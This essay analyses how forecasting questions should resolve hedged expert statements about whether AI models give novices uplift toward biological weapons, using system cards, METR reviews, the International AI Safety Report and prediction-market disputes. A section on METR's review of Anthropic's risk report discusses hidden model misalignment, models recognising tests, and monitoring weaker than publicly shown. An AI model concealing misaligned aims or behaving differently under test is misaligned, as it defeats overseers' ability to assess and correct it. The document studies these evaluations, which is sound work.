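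Whether an assessor can rule out uplift also depends on how much testing it has done. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Ho and Berg found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A company that runs no tests hasn't ruled out uplift, but it has no results that would lead it to publish a warning. Ho and Berg add that developers may have an incentive to test or report too little, because a bad result brings extra safeguards and delays. A forecaster therefore shouldn't take a company's silence as evidence that its model is safer than one whose developer "cannot rule out" uplift.

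### From "cannot rule out" to "treat as"

Anthropic has since changed its rules and its wording. In February 2026 it adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. *Section 2* summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on tests and safeguards published with the model. According to that summary, the new policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on the overall level of risk.

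Later cards worded their CB-1 assessments in several ways. Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having the capability, and it used the same verb for Claude Opus 5. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the less powerful Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses stronger wording in some places than in others.

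| Model | Anthropic's wording | What the wording commits Anthropic to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Could not "confidently rule out" uplift | It has not shown that the capability is absent |
| Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 | "Treat" the model as having CB-1 | It will handle the model as if the capability were present |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Uplift is "limited", with uncertainty | It believes that any uplift is small |
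| Claude Mythos 5.1, summary | "Judge" that the model has CB-1 | It believes that the capability is present |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, test results | "May cross" the CB-1 threshold | The capability is possible |

A developer can treat a model as dangerous without believing that it probably is, just as a hospital may treat a patient as infectious until her test results arrive. "Treat as" describes the developer's choice of safeguards, which it may have made when it thought the probability of danger was 10%.

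Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 contained one plain positive finding. The company thought that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding concerns capable groups, so it would not settle a question about people with basic training.

In the same card, Anthropic also judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, although this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. To cross CB-2, a model must functionally replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A model can give such a team significant uplift without replacing a specialist, so "significant uplift" and "below the threshold" can both be true.

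For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic again decided that the model did not reach CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it. He quotes a system card exercise in which 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a cutoff set in advance, an outsider can't tell how far these results were from CB-2.

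The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses all the company's models together, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. If the phrase "does not cross CB-2" appears in two cards, a resolver needs to check that both used the same definition.

Anthropic has partly replaced "cannot rule out" with positive judgments. It now makes some of these without qualification, mostly about well-resourced actors or about what a model can't do, but it still hedges its judgment on novices.

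### Three answers in one system card

The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a resolver three possible answers on whether the model can help novices. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, meaning the model "could meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but says it holds its judgments on chemical and biological risks with some uncertainty. In the main text, Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and notes that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing. After the automated tests, it concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

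The summary alone would give a resolver good grounds to report a positive finding, but the test results alone would not. Anthropic may have dropped qualifications when shortening the text, as writers often do, or it may have meant the summary to give its overall view, which draws on more than the automated tests. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on Claude Mythos 5, reports the same "difficult to say" for the earlier model, so Anthropic may also have carried the hedge over from one card to the next.

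The test results help to explain why Anthropic hesitated.

| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Result | Anthropic's line |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | Experts' average of 0.221 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 viruses | All 10, for "low concern" |

Claude Mythos 5.1 passed the first two thresholds, one by a single point on one task, but fell far short of the third. Anthropic doubts that the DNA test measures anything useful, because the automatic scoring can reject designs that might work and accept ones that wouldn't. It intends to stop reporting that test.

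Experts who used the model to plan attacks also disagreed. The biologists gave it a median uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The model made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures. People who knew how to challenge it were more likely to notice these mistakes, which makes its help less valuable to novices.

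In another exercise, teams of biologists and specialists in using language models worked together to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the teams with plant specialists from those with general microbiologists, although the plant specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average. This is evidence that the model can supply much of what one kind of expert knows and another doesn't. But every biologist had a doctorate, so the exercise is weak evidence of how much the model would help people with a basic technical background.

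### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic says in the same card that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable for a developer, because the answer would no longer change what it does, but it is a problem for a forecasting question. If Anthropic has no reason to find out whether a model can help novices, it may keep writing "may cross" or "treat as" until the question's deadline passes.

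A resolver also cannot infer what an assessor found from the safeguards it applied. Anthropic determined that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, but it still restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities, as it had for Claude Mythos 5. Resolution rules that treated restricted access as proof of dangerous capability would have produced the wrong answer on CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the newer model. The public can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations have to apply for Mythos.

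Sometimes a model's score reaches a developer's threshold and the developer still draws no conclusion. On a test of its ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. It could have made similar objections to some of its biology tests, but there it took the precaution of treating the model as having the capability.

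An announced safeguard may also have gaps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. This gap matters for a question about whether a company applied its safeguards, though it doesn't change what Anthropic believed about Claude Opus 4.

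### The International AI Safety Report and the institutes

The *International AI Safety Report* is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

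This sentence reports the companies' judgments, describing what their tests failed to show and how the companies responded. It would be true whether Bengio and colleagues agreed with the companies, thought them too cautious or had no view. If they had written, "We cannot rule out that current models meaningfully help novices," they would have been making the judgment themselves.

The difference matters when a question asks what the report "finds" or "concludes". A resolver could fairly answer that the report found that companies could not rule out assistance to novices, but it would be a mistake to answer that it found such assistance or tested for it. Bengio and colleagues describe their work as a synthesis of existing research.

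A question that requires two authorities to express the same concern could also count one piece of evidence twice. If Anthropic writes that it can't rule out uplift and Bengio and colleagues repeat this, both publications rely on the same set of tests.

If the report did make a judgment, it would also be unclear whose judgment it was. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and the British government owns the copyright. But according to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any particular contributor or any government. A forecasting question about what "a government AI institute" reports should therefore specify whether this publication counts.

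Bengio and colleagues use estimative language without attaching percentages. They write that adoption of AI "likely" remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also call it "plausible" that progress before 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. At most one of these mutually exclusive outcomes can have a probability above 50%, so "plausible" can't mean "more likely than not" here. A resolver shouldn't assume that "likely" means at least 66%, as it would in an IPCC report. The new edition does present more specific forecasts, drawing on research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute.

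The UK AI Security Institute tends to describe its results differently from the developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, reported a measured gain for non-experts, not that a gain could not be ruled out. This may be partly because the institute doesn't release models. A developer needs a conclusion about a threshold before it can choose its safeguards, while an institute can publish a measurement and leave that decision to others.

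The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models before release. In its 2025 account of biological risk, Anthropic said that such tests by CAISI and the British institute had helped it, but did not report what either one concluded. A developer's statement that an institute tested a model is therefore no evidence of what the institute found. If a question names CAISI as its resolution authority, the resolver needs a statement from CAISI.

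### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An assessor can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate. METR did this in October 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. US intelligence rules would call for stating the risk and the confidence in that estimate separately, although weaker evidence can also justify a less extreme estimate.

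In the risk report, Anthropic also claims that hidden, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", based on four narrower claims, two of which use "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they are independent. Suppose the odds start at even and each piece of evidence halves them. One piece would leave a probability of 33%, and four independent pieces about 6%. If all four depended on the same mistaken assumption, the probability could stay close to 33%. Anthropic acknowledges one possible shared weakness, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

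Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk, and a finding of low risk is no evidence of safety if the same methods would have produced it when the risk was high.

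In this review, METR thought the risk was low and also thought that Anthropic had not ruled out misalignment. Anthropic had "conservatively treated" a model as dangerous, but the summary of the Claude Mythos 5.1 card presented this as a judgment that the model was dangerous. An assessor can fail to rule out a risk whether it thinks the risk is low or thinks the model is dangerous, so a resolver needs a separate statement of what the assessor believes.

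The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because of some examples withheld from the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was "very low". METR could have made this criticism of the argument even if it thought the risk was very low.

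METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on much greater access to Anthropic's data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models covered by the August report were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a model can cross it while the risk is still low. A forecasting question about whether METR "agreed with Anthropic" would have to specify whether the agreement concerned the level of risk, the evidence or the threshold.

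## How should a question's rules assign each phrase to an outcome?

A phrase table is the part of a question's rules that matches each kind of phrase to an outcome. With a table, forecasters know in advance what an institute would have to write for the question to resolve Yes, and the resolver has less to interpret. To build one, the question writer has to decide how strong a statement must be to count.

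The example question was whether a government AI institute would report by 31 December 2027 that an AI model gives novices uplift towards a biological weapon. If the writer draws the line at "likely", the question becomes whether the institute will judge uplift to be at least likely.

### A table for a yes/no question

| What the institute writes | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flat finding: "the model provides uplift" | Yes | The claim is stronger than "likely" |
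| A likelihood term at or above the line: "likely", "probable", "very likely", "almost certain" | Yes | The US band for each term starts at 55% or higher |
| A term below the line: "roughly even chance", "unlikely", "remote" | No | The US band for each term ends at 55% or lower |
| "May", "might" or "could", without odds | No | The institute has given no probability |
| "Cannot be ruled out" | No | The institute hasn't excluded uplift, but it may think the chance is 6% or 90% |
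| "No evidence of uplift" | No | The institute hasn't judged uplift likely, though its tests may have been too weak to detect it |
| Uplift ruled out | No | The institute believes that the model lacks the capability |

The rules should count "may" as No, although forecasters are more likely to object to this than to any other assignment. If "may" counted as Yes, almost any cautious report would resolve the question Yes, and forecasters would mostly be predicting whether the institute publishes at all. Readers also agree far more about what "likely" means than about the weaker words, so the gap between "may" and "likely" is a good place to divide No from Yes.

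Ambiguous would be a poor fit for "may" because this question is about what the institute judged, and the institute clearly didn't judge uplift likely. It would also deny a score to forecasters who correctly expected a hedge. Ambiguous would suit a question about what the model can do, since the facts would still be unclear.

The drawback of the yes/no table is that five of its seven rows resolve to No, so the question would resolve the same way whether an institute was nearly convinced of uplift or had ruled it out.

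### Several ordered outcomes

A question with several ordered outcomes keeps more of this information. Here the outcomes run from 1, where the institute rules out uplift, to 5, where it finds uplift.

| What the institute writes | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flat finding | 5: Found | The institute has stated no doubt |
| A likelihood term at or above the line | 4: Judged likely | The institute thinks uplift is more probable than not, but allows for error |
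| "Roughly even chance" | 3: Left open | The probability is near the middle |
| "Unlikely" or a lower term | 2: Judged unlikely | The institute has given a low probability |
| "May", "might" or "could", without odds | 3: Left open | The institute has not leaned either way |
| "Cannot be ruled out" | 3: Left open, or 2 if the institute defines the phrase as "unlikely" | A failed exclusion gives no probability, but a definition can |
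| "No evidence of uplift" | 3: Left open, or 2 if the institute adds that its test would probably have detected uplift | A weak test often finds nothing |
| Uplift ruled out | 1: Ruled out | The institute has excluded the capability |

Forecasters divide 100% among the five outcomes. The ranked probability score, an extension of the Brier score, penalises distant misses more than near ones. It adds up a forecaster's probabilities from the lowest outcome to the highest, compares the running total at each step with the correct one, and sums the squared differences, so lower scores are better. If the institute leaves the matter open, a forecaster who gave 20% to "left open" and 80% to "judged likely" scores 0.64, while one who gave the 80% to "found" instead scores 1.28.

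A question with five outcomes has four boundaries where resolvers can disagree, compared with one for a yes/no question. But a dispute between neighbouring outcomes usually hurts forecasters' scores less than a dispute between Yes and No. A bigger problem is that AI assessors hedge so much that most of their statements would resolve as "left open".

### Likely uplift, failed exclusion and new safeguards

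The right outcome for a phrase depends on the question. For example, "cannot be ruled out" resolves "Was uplift judged likely?" as No and "Did testing fail to exclude uplift?" as Yes.

The exclusion question suits AI developers because their rule-out tests are designed to answer it. Flat findings, "likely" and "cannot be ruled out" would all count as Yes, and only a successful exclusion would count as No. "No evidence" is harder to place. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported no "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5, and *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's essay, points out that the company did not claim to be confident that the model couldn't help. OpenAI's tests had apparently not excluded uplift, but the company didn't say so. The rules should require an explicit statement for a Yes, because otherwise every untested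 model would count as a failure to exclude.

A third design resolves the question based on a developer's action, such as releasing a model with the stronger safeguards it reserves for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI stated plainly that it had activated such safeguards for ChatGPT agent, although one of its staff said the company "can't say for sure" that the model enables novices. The same staff member said that releasing it without protections would have been irresponsible (Fortune, 2025).

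A developer's action is still a poor substitute for a finding, and developers also change their policies. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people. One question was whether OpenAI would report a system with a "High" score for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks by the end of 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework behind those scores with one whose corresponding category covered only biological and chemical capability. In May, AI Digest announced in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* that the question would resolve as Ambiguous. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in the new category, and the final results published by Epoch AI list the question as Yes.

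The median forecast was 30%, which earns a Brier score of 0.49 if the question resolves Yes and no score if it resolves Ambiguous. A copy of the question on Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, was still unresolved in July 2026, with a forecast of 10%. Another question in the survey, about persuasion, ended without an answer because OpenAI had dropped that category. The rules could have avoided the confusion by stating that a renamed category counts if its threshold is similar, and that the question is annulled if the category is dropped.

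It was also unclear whether "treated as High" meant the same as "reported as having" a High score. *AI and Biological Risk*, written after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, records forecasts of 65% for the OpenAI question and 37% for whether Anthropic would announce by the end of the year that one of its systems "is ASL-3". Both companies had already taken the relevant precautions, Anthropic in May and OpenAI in July. Unless forecasters had missed the news, they must have been partly predicting how a resolver would interpret it.

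### Asking about a measurement

A question writer can avoid some hedges by asking about a measurement instead of a conclusion. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran large forecasting tournaments, did this with a question about Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader whose body investigators exhumed in 2012 to test for polonium, a radioactive poison. The project asked whether either the French or the Swiss inquiry would find elevated levels of polonium in his remains.

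In the keynote talk *Superforecasting*, Gardner (2016) uses the question about polonium in Arafat's remains to illustrate attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one. The tempting substitute was whether Israel had poisoned Arafat. To answer the actual question, a forecaster had to ask whether scientists could still detect polonium after eight years and consider every way it might have reached the body, including later contamination.

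*Forensics experts say polonium poisoning possible in arafat death* (2013) reports that the Swiss scientists had already found elevated polonium on some of Arafat's clothes, but concluded only that poisoning was a definite possibility. A resolver could have used the measurement, but would have struggled to apply that conclusion to a question about whether Arafat was poisoned. The word "either" also determined in advance how the question would resolve if the two inquiries disagreed. "Elevated" still needed a baseline, just as "uplift" does.

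The Forecasting Research Institute used measurable conditions in a survey about AI and biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI models had certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Anyone can check whether a test score meets that condition without interpreting a hedge.

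A measurement may still miss what the question writer cares about, since a high score on a virology test isn't the same as uplift. And if no institute runs a trial with novices by the deadline, a question about the trial's result will resolve No however capable the models are, unless the rules annul it.

### Whether there is uplift, and how much

"The model may provide uplift" leaves it uncertain whether the model helps at all and how much it helps. A phrase table that covers only whether the model helps would treat a trivial gain and a catastrophic one alike.

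The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports very different probabilities for the claim that AI helped at all and the claim that it at least doubled success. If we treat the trial's plausible range for the change in success (0.74 to 2.62 times) as a 95% range and assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the first probability is about 85% and the second is about 13%. An institute with these results could accurately write that uplift was "very likely" and that a doubling was "very unlikely".

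The question must set a minimum size of uplift, and the likelihood term must apply to uplift of at least that size. "Likely to provide some uplift" would not settle a question about substantial uplift. Neither would "may provide substantial uplift", because "may" doesn't state how likely the uplift is. A phrase such as "up to three times" describes the top of a range, so the resolver should use the institute's best estimate instead.

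### The rules around the table

A phrase table works only if the resolver knows which sentence to look up and whether the institute must use the question's own words. Polymarket, a betting platform, had trouble with this in a market on whether Iran's Fordow nuclear facility would be "destroyed" by the end of June 2025. Accrue's *Fordow nuclear facility destroyed before July?* reproduces the rules, which defined "destroyed" as underground enrichment facilities "rendered non-functional". The main source was to be official confirmation of the destruction from Iran or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though Struct's copy of the rules adds that a wide consensus of credible reporting could also count.

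According to *Polymarket Violated Its Own Rules*, a petition on behalf of people who had bet on No, the IAEA stated that the centrifuges were "no longer operational". The petitioners objected that the agency had not confirmed destruction and had made its judgment without visiting the site. Their account is partisan, but the rules did leave the matter open. "No longer operational" is close to the definition of "destroyed", yet an official who uses those words has not confirmed that anything was destroyed. The rules could have stated that any wording that meets the definition is enough, and specified whether a remote assessment counts.

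The resolver also needs a scale for authorities that have none, and no AI institute is known to publish one. The US scale is a reasonable default. The choice matters little when the threshold is "likely", because the US and UK bands for that word both start at 55%. If the institute gives a probability with a word, the probability should override the word.

A report's summary and main text can disagree, as they do in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rules should state which one counts before anyone knows which answer that choice favours. The repaired question uses the summary, because a sentence in the main text may concern only a single test.

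The rules should cover phrases with more than one hedge, because a resolver might otherwise multiply the hedges' probabilities. Openings such as "we believe" and "we assess" shouldn't change the outcome, so "we believe it likely" counts as "likely". When "may" modifies a likelihood term, as in "uplift may be likely", the phrase counts as "may". When a likelihood term modifies "could", as in "the model could probably help novices", the phrase counts as "probably", because "could" here describes an ability.

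Only the authority's own judgments should count. *Risky Business*, an article from the security nonprofit NTI, says OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "having" a high biological capability, whereas OpenAI wrote that it would "treat" the launch that way. A resolver who relied on the article would miss this distinction, which could decide a question. The same rule excludes remarks by individual staff and passages in which an institute reports what a company believes.

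Confidence levels shouldn't affect the outcome unless the question is about them. Under this rule, the CIA's low-confidence judgment that COVID-19 came from a laboratory counts as "likely". A question writer who wants only well-supported judgments can require "at least moderate confidence", but agencies have defined "moderate confidence" differently.

### Split panels and changes of mind

The debate over the origin of COVID-19 also shows why the rules must cover disagreement within a panel. In May 2021 ODNI said that two US intelligence agencies leaned towards a natural origin and one towards a laboratory accident, each with low or moderate confidence. Most of the others thought they had too little information to choose.

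Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2022, will the US Intelligence Community publicly state* asked whether the community as a whole would call a laboratory accident the more probable origin of COVID-19. It used the US directive's definitions of probability terms and closed as No. Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021) required a majority of the agencies to favour a laboratory leak, and also resolved No. A question about whether any agency leaned towards a laboratory accident would have been a Yes from the start. The writer of a majority rule also has to decide whether undecided members count. In May 2021, a majority of the three agencies that leaned either way favoured a natural origin, but they were far short of a majority of all the agencies.

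Experts can change their minds. Scientific American's *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren't Scientific Conclusions* reports that the US Energy Department first favoured a natural origin for SARS-CoV-2 and later a laboratory leak, both times with low confidence. ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025) reports that the CIA's shift in 2025 came from a review of existing information, not new intelligence. The first qualifying statement can settle a question about whether an agency *will state* something by a deadline, but a question about what the agency believes *on* the deadline requires its latest statement.

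A Polymarket dispute in June 2026 was partly about how a question's rules applied to the wording of an agreement. Traders had bet on whether the United States and Iran would reach a permanent peace deal, and the market's trading volume exceeded $345 million, according to The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*. The rules required an agreement to state explicitly that hostilities had ended for good. Both countries announced an agreement, but critics noted that it included a 60-day ceasefire and left major issues open. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* reported that President Trump called it a "memorandum of understanding" after the deadline.

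Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* quotes the objection that the United States never officially announced a permanent end to the fighting, and that Iran withdrew its own announcement before the deadline. Question writers can address both problems by giving authorities a short period to cancel a statement by formally withdrawing it, and by ignoring informal remarks after the deadline.

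### Silence and the final judge

A question about what the institute will publish should resolve No if it publishes nothing relevant by the deadline. The rules should name the web pages the resolver has to check, since a search can miss a report that exists. They should also cover what happens if the institute closes or changes its name.

No table can cover every phrase. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. A resolver can infer that this means "not yet", but the phrase fits none of the table's seven rows. Someone has to decide how to classify such phrases, and the choice of that person matters.

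Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April. No qualifying agreement was reached, but someone proposed Yes early, and voters upheld that answer when it was challenged. Voters may hold bets on the outcome they are deciding, and UMA has no independent reviewer to correct a manipulated vote. Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone appeal to a second, more trusted reviewer by posting a deposit.

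They also found that more than half of the challenges in their data concerned outcomes proposed before the specified time. A rule against settling early is enough to resolve most of these disputes, so the final judge can focus on disputes about meaning.

### The repaired question

With these rules, the example question could read as follows.

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation publish a judgment that an AI model is at least likely to give novices substantial uplift in producing a known biological weapon? A novice has at most an undergraduate science degree and no professional laboratory experience. Uplift is the gain over similar novices who have internet search but no AI model. It is substantial if the institute's best estimate is that success at least doubles, or if the institute calls the gain "significant",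 "substantial" or "meaningful". Production means laboratory work on the agent or a harmless stand-in, not just a written plan. The model's safeguards may be on or off, and the institute need not name the model. An unhedged finding, "likely", "probable", a stronger term or equivalent wording resolves the question Yes. Weaker wording does not, including "may", "might", "could", "cannot be ruled out" and "no evidence", and nor does a finding that rules uplift out. The resolver ranks terms by the institute's published scale or, if it has none, the scale in US directive ICD 203. A printed probability overrides the word, and its lower end must be at least 55%. The resolver uses the overall conclusion in the summary, and consults the main text only if the summary is unclear or missing. Openings such as "we believe" do not affect the outcome, and neither do confidence levels. "May be likely" counts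 as "may", and "could probably" counts as "probably". Only the institute's own published judgments count, not its reports of what others think or remarks by its staff. If it reports a divided panel without a joint conclusion, a majority of all members, including the undecided, must support the judgment. One institute's judgment is enough, and the question resolves Yes 30 days after the first qualifying statement unless the institute formally withdraws it within that time. If neither institute's publications page has a qualifying statement by the deadline, the question resolves No. A successor body replaces an institute that closes, and administrators annul the question if both close without successors. Three named judges with no stake in the outcome decide any case these rules leave open, by majority and with published reasons.

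The next table applies these rules to real statements. All of them predate 2027 and most come from companies, so none could settle the question. The table treats each statement as if one of the two institutes had published it in 2027 and was writing about biological weapons.

| Statement | Yes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute: non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol | No | A protocol is a written plan |
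| UK AI Security Institute: novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" | No | There is no comparison with people who lacked a model |
| MI5's head: AI could change the biological weapons threat | No | "Could" has no odds, and the statement isn't about novices |
| OpenAI, early 2025: "on the cusp" of helping novices | No | The models can't do it yet |
| Claude Opus 4: Anthropic could not "confidently rule out" uplift | No | A failed exclusion isn't a judgment that uplift is likely |
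| ChatGPT agent: no "definitive evidence", but treated as "High" | No | OpenAI chose its safeguards without reaching a finding |
| Claude Mythos 5: "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" | No | The finding is flat, but it isn't about novices |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5: "treat" as having CB-1 | No | "Treat" describes a precaution |
| Claude Sonnet 5: uplift is "limited" | No | The gain is too small |
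| Claude Mythos 5.1: Anthropic "judges" that the model has CB-1 | Yes | The summary has a positive judgment, and rule 6 sets aside its stated uncertainty |
| *International AI Safety Report*: companies "could not rule out the possibility" | No | The sentence reports other people's judgments |

Only one of the eleven is a Yes, and that result depends on the rule about summaries. If the main text took priority, it would be a No because of Anthropic's remark that it was "difficult to say with full confidence". Claude Opus 4 would be a Yes under the exclusion question, and ChatGPT agent would be a Yes under a question about stronger safeguards. A forecaster who expects assessors to keep writing as they have should therefore give the repaired question a low probability, even if she thinks the models are dangerous.

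### Language models as resolvers

A language model could check a report against these rules in seconds. Recent studies of models as resolvers used ordinary forecasting questions and outdated models, so the error rates they found are probably higher than those of current models, but the kinds of mistake are still informative.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026), three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched the web to resolve 1,499 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on the 131 where they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the resolutions by hand and found four errors. In two of them, the system answered Yes or No when it should have annulled the question. The Gemini copies would not have annulled any questions on their own, partly because they accepted search snippets without checking whether the rules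 allowed the source. This is risky for hedged statements, since a snippet or headline can easily leave out the hedge.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results for 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Three models voting separately, weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
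| Three models debating | About 76% |
| Unanimous and highly confident answers only (47% of questions) | 97.9% |

Voting helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of three models that were each right 82% of the time would have been right about 91% of the time. Kota attributes the poor results of debate to confident models persuading correct ones to change their answers. The debating models seldom changed an answer, and they went from right to wrong about as often (45 times) as from wrong to right (43 times).

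Some errors came from misreading the rules. One question was whether the word "Star" would appear in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, but a model interpreted it as being about a performer called Star. On another question, all three models had evidence that a US budget bill would cut Medicaid by more than the required amount, but answered No because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. Kota counts this as a mistake, but requiring an explicit statement could be an advantage for a question about an institute's wording.

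Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested models on harder cases, using 259 disputed Polymarket markets. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final ruling 89.6% of the time, and GPT-4o matched it 78.4% of the time. But a ruling can itself be wrong. One disputed market, with over $200 million in trading, was about whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit. He wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, and many traders rejected the final ruling of No.

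Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a market's rules whether it would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers infer that disputes arise mainly from unexpected events and conflicting reports, and less from unclear rules. If so, even a careful phrase table would prevent fewer disputes than its author hopes. But the models may have been bad at spotting weak rules, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether rewriting the rules reduces disputes.

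None of these studies gave a model a phrase table and a hedged expert report. Supplying the full report would remove most of the search errors, but not the misreadings. It would be sensible to have models from different companies answer separately, without debate, and quote the sentence and the rule they relied on. A person would then check every Yes and every disagreement. This would not take long, as the expert who worked with Bosse and colleagues averaged 13 minutes per question.

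### Does the table reward knowledge of house style?

One partly true objection to phrase tables is that forecasters can win by studying how an institute writes instead of how dangerous AI is. The forecaster described earlier put the chance that an institute would become convinced of uplift at 30%. Suppose she also thinks that a convinced institute has a 30% chance of saying so flatly, a 20% chance of writing "likely" and a 50% chance of writing "may". Under the phrase table she should forecast 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, half her probability that the institute becomes convinced.

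Without the table, she would have to predict how the resolver will read the phrase as well as the institute's style. If she thinks there is an even chance that the resolver accepts "may" as a Yes, her forecast rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5 percentage points, to 22.5%. That increase comes from uncertainty about the resolver, not about AI or the institute, and the table removes it.

Question writers can also make style matter less. Under the repaired rules, "we judge", "probably", "likely" and a printed 70% all produce the same outcome, so it doesn't matter which one an institute prefers. A companion question about a measurement, such as whether any published trial will find that AI at least doubles novices' success, would depend much less on wording. If forecasters gave the measurement 40% and the institute's judgment 10%, readers could see that the 10% didn't mean forecasters thought uplift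 improbable.

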